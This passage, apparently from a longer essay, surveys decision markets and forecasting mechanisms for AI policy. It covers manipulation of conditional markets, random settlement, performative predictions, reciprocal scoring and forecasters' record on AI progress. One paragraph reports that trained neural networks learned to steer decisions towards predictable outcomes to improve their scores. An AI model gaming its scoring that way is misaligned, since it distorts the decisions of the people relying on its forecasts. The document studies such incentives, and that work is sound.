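The argument shows that traders' private information can be a confounder, but it doesn't show how often this would change a decision. At those prices the market would approve the statue in good times and bad, so approval would soon stop being informative, and its price would fall to 0.63. The statue could then win only if traders believed that only terrible news would lead to rejection. A trader with enough money who thought this belief too pessimistic could buy the contracts on rejection at 0.60, push their price above that of approval, and expect them to pay 0.65. The critic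 also has little evidence from real markets. The main case is an old internal market at Ford, where traders overrated car features that the company might put through consumer research, perhaps because they assumed that a feature worth testing must have some merit.

### Why some decisions would have to be random

Prices can also be wrong because a trader deliberately misleads the decision maker. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever has the better forecast. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3.

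If the trader corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and cancels the solar market. The trader then earns nothing, because they did not improve the wind forecast. The trader does better by correcting the solar forecast and also claiming that wind has no chance of profit. The company then invests in solar, and the trader can expect 2/9 of a point for the correction, using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. Nobody will find out that the wind forecast was false. The company has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of the 2/5 chance it could have had.

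*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that traders lose no money by lying about an option that is then not chosen, because the exchange voids the market for that option. In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make every trader honest in a market that always selects the option with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), extended the proof to any market that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about such an option, any given report earns both of them the same expected score, because nobody will try the option. No scoring rule can therefore give each of them a reason to report their own belief.

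Chen and colleagues also showed how to restore honesty. The decision-maker must give every option some chance of being chosen, and divide each trader's score by the chance of the option that was chosen. If that chance is φ, the trader's expected score for a forecast about the option is

φ × (score / φ) = score

This is what the trader would expect in an ordinary prediction market on each option, so the trader no longer gains by steering the decision. Suppose the energy company has a 99% chance of investing in wind and a 1% chance of investing in solar. Correcting the solar forecast now earns the trader about 22 points if the company picks solar, which is still 2/9 of a point on average. Lying about wind loses 0.32 points on average, so the trader does better by telling the truth about both.

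Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will neglect the less likely ones. Students will take every question equally seriously only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be marked.

The theorem covers traders who care only about the expected score of their current forecast. Someone who can trade more than once might mislead the others first and profit by correcting them later. The theorem also assumes that traders have no stake in the decision, which would be untrue of an AI company betting on a law that would cost it billions. Chen and colleagues found that a decision-maker can avoid random choices by asking a single expert for a recommendation and rewarding them according to the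 result, but that gives up the advantage of combining what many people know. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a report on a new design for group decisions, still describes making real decisions with something like a prediction market as a hard problem.

### What a 1% chance would cost

Suppose a government follows the market on the hypothetical AI law but leaves a 1% chance of doing the opposite. If the market favours the law, this lottery raises the risk of catastrophe by an average of 0.015 percentage points (1% of the 1.5-point difference). That increase is small, and better estimates might justify it. But a government that did this for 100 decisions would have a 63% chance of choosing the option it thought worse at least once. If that happened with the AI law, it would have to explain to voters that they faced a 3.7% risk of catastrophe instead of 2.2% because of a lottery.

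Choosing at random can also magnify traders' gains and losses. When an option that had a 1% chance of being chosen is selected, the exchange must multiply gains and losses by 100, so a trader who would have lost $1,000 in an ordinary market loses $100,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects to these huge swings in payments and to choosing options forecast to be worse. It looks for a way to score forecasts against proxies so that the decision-maker can avoid random choices.

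Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to protect traders from such losses. Traders buy contracts that pay 1/φ dollars if the decision-maker picks the option and the event happens, and nothing otherwise. Traders can't lose more than they paid, but the organiser may owe far more than it received. An organiser that sells 1,000 contracts on the 1% option for 30 cents each takes in $300 and may have to pay out $100,000, at $100 each. Since traders can buy any number of contracts, no deposit from the organiser is sure to cover the payouts. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on the risk.

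The essay *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* is more optimistic. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for rather than what it causes.) An organiser could settle a market only 0.1% of the time and multiply the stakes by 1,000. Insurance should cost little more than the average payout, because a random draw is unrelated to an insurer's other risks. Or the organiser could open 1,000 markets and announce that it will settle only one, drawn at random. A single budget would cover all of them, and traders could use the same money in every market. But the organiser would need 1,000 questions worth asking and would have to decide the drawn question at random.

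When a market settles few of its bets, larger payoffs can remove the advantage this gives a manipulator. Suppose officials use a market to choose between two contractors, and the worse one would make $1 million from the job. In 1% of cases, officials choose by coin flip and settle the bets. In the rest, they refund the bets and hire the contractor with the higher price 80% of the time. The worse contractor gains $792,000 on average by keeping its price higher, and its bets count against it in only 0.5% of cases. It could therefore risk losing $158 million in those cases and still come out ahead on average. Multiplying payoffs by 200 raises its expected loss to what it would be in an ordinary market, which removes the advantage.

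Hanson has proposed a more limited form of randomization, in which a futarchy would randomly reject about 5% of the changes it was going to accept but never adopt a change it had meant to reject. This gives good estimates of what happens without a policy, but estimates of what happens with it can still be biased.

One project has used random selection on a large scale. In 2019 the US research agency DARPA began a programme to rate how far it could trust 3,000 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Other teams would repeat about 100 of the studies with new data and test about 150 findings on existing data. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe how they asked people to bet on whether each finding would hold up. Traders in an ordinary market would have studied only the findings they expected someone to test. Under the team's rules, a correct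 bet on a finding with a 5% chance of being tested pays 20 times the normal amount if someone tests it and nothing if no one does, so traders have a reason to think about every finding.

In the first round, 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 findings, or about six per finding. Results could take a year to arrive, so the team also paid monthly prizes using a scoring method that didn't need the results. The testers chose which studies to repeat at random, and the team only hoped that prices might later guide them towards doubtful ones. The project shows that people will bet even when most bets never pay, but it doesn't show that prices lead to better choices. Random selection also risked little here, since repeating an uninteresting study only wastes some money.

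### When the proposer can also bet

Random settlement gives traders a reason to bet according to their real estimates, but some people have more to gain from the decision than from the bets. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 analysis, examines cryptocurrency organisations, such as MetaDAO, that judge proposals by token price. It finds several ways for a proposer to get a harmful proposal approved.

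If the proposer will receive a large payment and the loss is spread thinly over thousands of token holders, the proposer may be willing to spend more on holding up the proposal's conditional price than anyone else will spend on pushing it down. A vague proposal also discourages opponents from betting, because the proposer may know something good about it that they don't. A proposer can even threaten to harm the organisation if it rejects the proposal, which makes approval look better without creating anything of value.

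The coin market's bias can also help proposers. In one example, an organisation considers spending $600,000 on a marketing campaign that has a 20% chance of being worth $1.2 million and an 80% chance of being worth only $100,000. On average, the organisation would lose $280,000. But traders expect approval mainly if good news arrives before the market closes, so the price conditional on approval can rise high enough for the proposal to pass.

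The analysis recommends having human reviewers reject vague, threatening or unenforceable proposals before trading starts. It admits that these reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's. It also recommends making the decision by lot in some markets.

A reader thought the danger was more theoretical than practical. The reader argued that if an organisation approves one proposal that takes 2% of its funds, token holders will expect more such proposals, so they will value the token at 5% or 10% less if it passes. The author replied that approval might only reveal that the organisation was already easy to exploit. If the price fell for that reason, it would again reflect an existing weakness rather than an effect of approval.

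AI companies have far more at stake in some safety laws than the $250,000 that MetaDAO's proposer spent in a failed attempt to buy a decision. A market on such a law would need either enough money from opposing traders to absorb the companies' bets or limits on who may trade. Those limits would exclude some of the best-informed people.

### Which AI safety choices could be random?

A decision-maker loses least by choosing at random when the options seem almost equally good. Suppose a foundation has 40 similar applications for AI safety research and can fund 20. It could choose by lot and open two markets on each application, both forecasting whether the team will publish within two years a method that outsiders can reproduce. One market would apply if the application is funded and the other if it is not. Each application has a 50% chance of being funded, so the foundation would only need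 to double the payoffs. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Hanson suggested a similar use of decision markets for foreign aid, with forecasts of how much each project would reduce deaths in a region.

Once the foundation has drawn lots, it can compare the funded and unfunded teams without any market. But with only 20 teams in each group, it would detect only a large difference. The markets would add a forecast for each team before the foundation spent any money. Over several years, the foundation could check whether the prices had predicted which teams a grant helped most.

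Checking published research would be easier still. Liu and colleagues propose markets on whether AI papers can be reproduced, and a funder could do the same for safety research. It might choose ten of 200 papers at random, pay outside teams to repeat the experiments, and multiply the payoffs on those ten by 20. The prices for the other 190 papers would show which results traders doubted.

An AI company choosing between two monitoring tools could assign them to its projects at random and compare how many planted attacks each catches. With hundreds of projects, it would have little need for a market. A regulator could choose at random which companies to inspect each month. If a new reporting rule must eventually apply to thirty companies, the regulator could randomize their starting order, and traders could bet on incidents at the companies that start early and at those that start late.

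Parliament could settle some details of an AI law by random draw, but it could hardly decide that way whether to pass the law. A company that thought a model might cause a catastrophe also couldn't defend releasing it because a draw with a 1% chance of release came up. Without a random draw, conditional prices reflect both the effects of a decision and what the decision would indicate about other conditions. Someone then has to judge how much of the difference in prices is due to the decision's effects.

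## Scoring forecasts that change the outcome or never resolve

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. People who publish forecasts of an AI catastrophe usually hope to affect the outcome. If a warning leads companies and governments to act, the catastrophe becomes less likely, so the warning is self-defeating. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that the same thing happens when people build dikes because they expect floods, or change their behaviour because they expect a pandemic.

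### When prevention makes the warning look wrong

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s, experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail at the start of 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed.

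Sceptics noted that countries such as Italy and Russia had prepared much less but had almost as few problems. Defenders of the repairs replied that these countries depended less on computers and could use software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. They also pointed to faults that programmers had missed. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong screening results for Down's syndrome.

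Both sides may be partly right. Programmers fixed real faults, but that doesn't show every expensive repair was worth making. Comparing countries can't settle the matter, because those with the most to lose also tended to prepare the most. A warning about human extinction would be even harder to judge, since there would be no unprepared country to compare with.

The essay on self-defeating predictions suggests that climate scientists hesitate to publish forecasts that allow for future cuts in emissions, because such forecasts might calm the fears that lead to the cuts. An AI safety group could have the same worry about forecasts that allow for the response to its warnings.

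### Why the best score goes to an exaggeration

Suppose a research group will publish its estimate, p, of the chance of a serious AI accident next year. If it publishes 0%, the risk is 40%. For every ten points it adds to the forecast, companies take enough extra care to lower the risk by three points:

true risk = 0.40 − 0.30p

If the group publishes 40%, it correctly describes the risk in a world without a warning, but the warning lowers the risk to 28%. Over many such cases the group would look alarmist. To be right after publication, it needs a self-consistent forecast, one that equals the risk it produces:

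p = 0.40 − 0.30p, so p = 0.40 / 1.30 = 0.308

A group paid by the Brier score would do better to publish something else. Writing r for the true risk, the expected penalty is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

In an ordinary forecast the second term is fixed, but here r depends on p. Substituting 0.40 − 0.30p for r gives 1.6p² − 1.1p + 0.4, which is lowest at p = 1.1 / 3.2 = 0.344.

| Published forecast | True risk after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
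|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 0.244 |
| 30.8% (self-consistent) | 30.8% | 0.213 |
| 34.4% (best score) | 29.7% | 0.211 |
| 40% | 28% | 0.216 |

If the group raises its forecast by one point from 30.8%, the inaccuracy adds about 0.0002 to its expected penalty. But the higher forecast also makes the accident less likely and so easier to predict, which lowers the penalty by about 0.0012. Switching to the log score hardly helps, because the forecast with the best expected score is then 34.2%, still above 30.8%.

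Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this is the normal situation. For any strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only the honest forecast gets the best expected score in ordinary conditions, they can construct a case where a different forecast scores better. If the forecast's influence varies smoothly and isn't specially chosen, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. They also limit how large the error can be. Under the Brier score, the gap between the forecast and the true risk is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. The accident example reaches that limit:

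0.30 × (0.50 − 0.344) = 0.047

Very small and very large probabilities are furthest from 50%, which is a problem for forecasts of extinction. Suppose a risk is 2% without a warning, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The self-consistent forecast, which matches the resulting risk, is 1.8%. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is 5.8%, which would leave a true risk of 1.4%. Under the log score, it is 2.7%, with a true risk of 1.7%. So even when a forecast has little influence on the outcome, a fourfold exaggeration can score best, and the log score's advantage for small probabilities is larger here than in ordinary forecasting.

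A forecast may also be self-consistent and still do harm. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once published. If the newspaper published 90% and a run followed, the forecast would have helped cause the run despite being accurate.

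### What it would take to restore honesty

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes paying forecasters a fixed fee rather than paying for accuracy, and penalizing them if an audit finds that they misreported their belief. They can then gain only by avoiding a failed audit. If the penalty is instead added to an ordinary proper score, increasing it brings the forecast that pays best closer to the truth, but generally leaves some reason to exaggerate.

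The auditor must be more likely to catch a large lie than a small one, and must never penalise an honest forecaster. Chan suggests that investigators could demand a financial institution's documents, but admits that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. Chan also admits that it is unclear how to penalise an AI system. An auditor could check whether a safety group's private estimates matched its public estimate, but not whether the estimates were right.

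Chan also defines honesty differently from Oesterheld and colleagues. For Chan, an honest forecaster should report the probability as it stood before the forecast, which is 40% in the accident example. Oesterheld and colleagues would want 31%. A company deciding whether to take precautions needs the 40% figure, while an insurer setting next year's premiums needs the 31% figure. Forecasters should state which of the two probabilities they are publishing.

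For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules under which the expert's best forecast is as close to self-consistent as the organiser likes. The organiser has to know an upper limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome, and the stakes become very uneven. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. For questions with three or more possible answers, such as no accident, a minor accident or a catastrophe, they prove that no proper scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistent.

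Prediction markets do better in this model. If each trader has only a small effect on the price, none can gain much by changing the outcome, and the price settles close to a self-consistent forecast. A market dominated by one rich trader would lose this advantage.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, makes forecasters compete because a single forecaster can gain by misreporting. Suppose a company will choose between safeguard A, which has a 50% chance of working, and safeguard B, which has a 25% chance. A single forecaster paid by the log score expects a penalty of 0.69 if the company chooses A and 0.56 if it chooses B, because B's failure is easier to predict. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming that A has only a 20% chance, so that the company chooses B.

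Hudson would hire a second forecaster and pay each one their own score minus the other's. The company would also believe the more favourable forecast for each safeguard. If the rival honestly gives A a 50% chance, the company chooses A despite the lie. The liar then expects a penalty of 0.92, while the rival expects 0.69. The liar would not have gained by steering the company to B either, because the rival can predict B just as well.

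The same subtraction fixes the accident example. Suppose two forecasters state p₁ and p₂, the group publishes the average, and each receives their own Brier penalty minus the other's. The term r(1 − r) is the same for both, so it cancels, leaving the first forecaster with

(1.3p₁² − 0.8p₁) − (1.3p₂² − 0.8p₂)

This is lowest at p₁ = 0.8 / 2.6 = 0.308, whatever the second forecaster says.

Hudson's proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, which is far from true of people arguing about AI risk. The experiments used small neural networks in an artificial task with eight possible actions. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to steer decisions towards predictable outcomes. Competition prevented this, and also reduced the behaviour in networks that had already learned it.

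### Forecasting each response separately

Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. A reader of the essay on self-defeating predictions pointed out that one always exists if the true risk changes smoothly with the forecast, but a fixed threshold can make the risk jump. Suppose a regulator will stop an AI project if the published risk reaches 10%. The risk is 15% if the project continues and 2% if it stops. A forecast of 10% or more makes the risk 2%, and a lower forecast makes it 15%, so every forecast is wrong.

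The essay recommends conditional forecasts instead. The forecaster says 15% if the project continues and 2% if it stops, and both numbers stay correct whatever the regulator does. The essay adds that conditional forecasts would reveal the different responses people assume, without saying so, when they estimate AI risk.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when this succeeds. The condition has to account for every way the forecast affects the outcome, and nothing else may affect both the condition and the outcome. The condition "if the regulator stops the project" fails this test when an alarming forecast also makes the company's engineers more careful before the regulator decides.

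Ordinary scoring may not elicit a correct conditional forecast even when one exists, partly because nobody tests the forecasts for options that aren't chosen. One remedy from Boeken and colleagues is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the person using the forecast, plus a small bonus for accuracy. That person must choose the best option according to the forecast and be able to assign a numerical value to each outcome. The bonus must also be smaller than the difference in value between any two options, or the forecaster could gain by steering the choice to earn it. An AI company could perhaps pay for advice on monitoring tools this way, but a government probably couldn't wait until 2100 to see how well an AI law had turned out before paying its advisers.

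Their other remedy is to remove the reward for making an outcome predictable. In the accident example, this would mean penalising the group only by (p − r)², which is zero at the self-consistent forecast. Nobody observes r directly, but an organiser can estimate the penalty if the same conditions produce several outcomes. Suppose a forecaster says that 20% of companies will have an incident under a new rule, and five out of ten do. The squared gap is (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. Some of that gap is probably luck, so the organiser subtracts 0.5 × 0.5 / 9 = 0.028, leaving a penalty of 0.062. This correction is exactly right on average if the outcomes are independent.

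This approach needs at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs, so it could work for incidents at many companies but not for the fate of one civilisation.

### Bets that nobody could collect

Nobody could collect on a contract that pays out if humanity dies out, so its price would be close to zero whatever traders believed. A bet can avoid this problem if the doubter pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted that AI would end the world by 2030, paid $100 to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared it might. If the world still exists at the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

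The terms of such a bet tell us little about anyone's probability, because the bet is also a loan. If i is the interest rate at which the borrower could otherwise get money, after inflation, the borrower breaks even when

1 − risk = 100 × (1 + i)¹³ / 200

This gives a risk of about 35% at 2% interest, but about 6% at 5% interest. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay, and the borrower gains only if they can use the money before the end. Survival to 2030 would settle the debt but wouldn't show whether a 5% estimate had been too high.

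Traders would also earn very little by correcting the price in a market on extinction by 2100, because the payout is so far away. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth less than three cents today.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

If no event can settle a question in time, an organiser can reward people for predicting one another's answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into two teams and score each person by how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

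Reciprocal scoring can also be applied to forecasts that no event could resolve, such as what would happen if a government imposed a mask mandate immediately and everything else stayed the same.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. In each case, no forecaster would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if the others know that one of them always works hard, and all expect careful work to lead to the same number, the others can win only by working carefully too.

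Forecasters have a reason to ignore private information that the other team is unlikely to have. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Karger and colleagues also suggest keeping team membership anonymous so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on answers.

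They tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. The organisers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. In one, the five people with the best Brier scores won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to those whose forecasts were closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, the organisers drew the winners at random. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better. The second measure also counts how well people judged the range of likely values.

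| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error including the range |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal and ordinary scoring did not differ significantly on the main measure (p = 0.40), and reciprocal scoring was slightly worse on the second measure (p = 0.03). People scored by either method clearly did better than people with no reward for accuracy.

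The result shows that predicting good forecasters can motivate people about as well as predicting events. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on what happened, so their incentives depended on real outcomes. This would not be true of two teams forecasting extinction, since each would be predicting the other. The participants could also look up recent figures for most of the quantities.

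In a second study, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 Covid policies would affect deaths in the United States. Karger and colleagues report that the teams converged and their recommendations held up well in hindsight. This study is closer to judging AI policies, though epidemiologists had far more data on infections than anyone has on AI catastrophes.

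### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies a similar idea to a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, as measured against the final forecast instead of the true outcome.

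Suppose the forecast before yours was 10% and you say 15%. Your payment is your log score minus the previous forecaster's, both measured against the final forecast. If the final forecast is 20%, you gain 0.035, and if it is 5%, you lose 0.034. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecast and has some information of their own, so there is reason to expect their answer to be the best available guide to the truth. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, these payments are all zero.

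Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start with the same beliefs, and then each receive evidence that is independent of the others' evidence given the truth. The market also needs enough people for the final forecast to contain much information that earlier forecasters lacked.

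Forecasters of AI risk don't fit this description well. In theory, rational people who start with the same beliefs and keep exchanging their estimates must eventually agree. The sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration exchanged arguments for eight weeks and barely changed their forecasts. They may have started with different beliefs or reasoned imperfectly, and the proof assumes neither happens. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that the few experiments with related methods have given mixed results.

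A simpler alternative is an ordinary market that settles at its own closing price. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), calls such a market a bubble, because nothing outside it gives the asset a value. It describes a market that correctly predicted 75% of the results when researchers repeated published studies. The organisers settled the bets at the final prices because the repeat studies took so long. The market's accuracy is no evidence for markets that settle themselves, since the traders had expected real results to decide their bets.

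### How a shared mistake survives

The mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster's information is centred on the truth, so individual errors cancel out and the best guess about other people's answers is also the best guess about the world. If the forecasters all make the same mistake, the two guesses differ.

Suppose an influential paper has convinced both teams that a risk is 10%, when it is really 1%. One forecaster finds the flaw in the paper but can't tell the other team. If the outcome were observed and scored with the Brier score, stating 1% instead of 10% would lower this forecaster's expected penalty by (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081. Under reciprocal scoring with the same squared penalty, stating 1% would raise the penalty by 0.0081 because the other team still says 10%, so the forecaster would score better by staying at 10%.

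A self-resolving market can even enlarge a shared mistake. Suppose the first estimate of a risk is 1%, and ten forecasters have all read a report that should double the odds. If each wrongly treats it as new evidence, they double the odds ten times:

(1 / 99) × 2¹⁰ = 10.3, or a probability of 91%

Counting the report once would have given a forecast of about 2%. The market scores each change against the final forecast, so every increase counted as an improvement. It pays the people who made those increases and gives everyone else a flat fee.

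In their later work on existential risk, Karger and colleagues advise organisers to treat such scores cautiously, as imperfect proxies. They would trust the scores only if using them reduced random variation or bias in people's estimates, or if the scores predicted events that someone could check. They also suggest attaching a reciprocal question to every long-range question that will eventually resolve, so that forecasters get some feedback at once. An organiser could do the same with questions that resolve in a year and see whether the people who best predict their peers also best predict events. If they do, that would support using the method for similar questions, but the test could still miss a mistake confined to beliefs about extinction.

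### The question about other panellists

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks experts for forecasts about AI. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario most closely matched the world. In 2025 the institute reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

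Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the discrepancy, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained why it mattered in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert's own belief about AI can differ from what they expect the panel's most common answer to be, and both can differ from how many panellists they expect to give each answer.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of panellists to say so, and if it doesn't, they still expect 20% to say so. "Rapid" would then be the most common answer only if progress really was rapid, so its chance of coming first is also 23%. The expected share of panellists is higher:

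0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The survey scored answers by squared error, so the best answer would be 36%. Under absolute error, it would have been 20%, the share in the likelier case.

Working backwards shows how little the published figure reveals. An expert with the same view of the panel who correctly answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance:

(23% − 20%) / (90% − 20%) = 4%

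An expert who misread the question and gave their own probability would have meant 23%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The mistake is understandable because the question was three and a half pages long and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came closest, which would make a direct question hard to score. Asking about the whole panel also reduces the influence of an expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Karger added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence and that the error did not greatly affect them.

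titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report, but thought the question important because few of the 18 in the survey asked about AI progress as a whole. A forecast that half the panel will say "rapid" might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel to recognise it. It might equally come from someone who expects the panellists to answer at random. The suggested remedy is to ask experts directly how likely each scenario is, and then ask separately what they expect the panel to say. The organisers could score the second answer in 2030, and readers would know from the first what the experts believed about AI.

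## How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Questions about AI's test scores, revenue and abilities can be scored from public facts, without a panel's opinion, and enough have now resolved to give forecasters a track record. Most people expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, though they also expected some effects that have been slow to appear. A safety funder can tolerate some of these errors because they leave the best intervention ranked first, but others reverse the ranking.

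### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the results that AI went on to achieve:

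| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Taken alone, a typical question from the table favours the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying down each column gives a ratio of about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the four questions are independent. The same advance in language models lies behind all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

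The experts' lead disappears when all 38 questions are counted. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favored the formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the formula that continues the trend.

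The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

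Participants' short-term accuracy did not show whose estimates for 2100 to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, so the data rule out a strong link but not a weak one. Most of the questions were also not about AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at judging whether people will lose control of AI. There is therefore about as little basis as there was in 2022 for choosing between the median superforecaster's 0.38% risk of extinction from AI and the median expert's 3%.

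More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Newer forecasts that were still too low

Forecasters in 2022 had not yet seen ChatGPT. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025, had used such systems for years and still underestimated AI progress over the next few months.

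In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The jump amounted to a few problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15, that GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them.

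A second LEAP forecast concerned METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

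*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many forecasts with what happened in the following 18 months. Todd, who belongs to the LEAP panel, argued in a March 2025 article that AGI might well arrive by 2030, yet about half of the article's figures were too low. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

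The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with $1 million prizes, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

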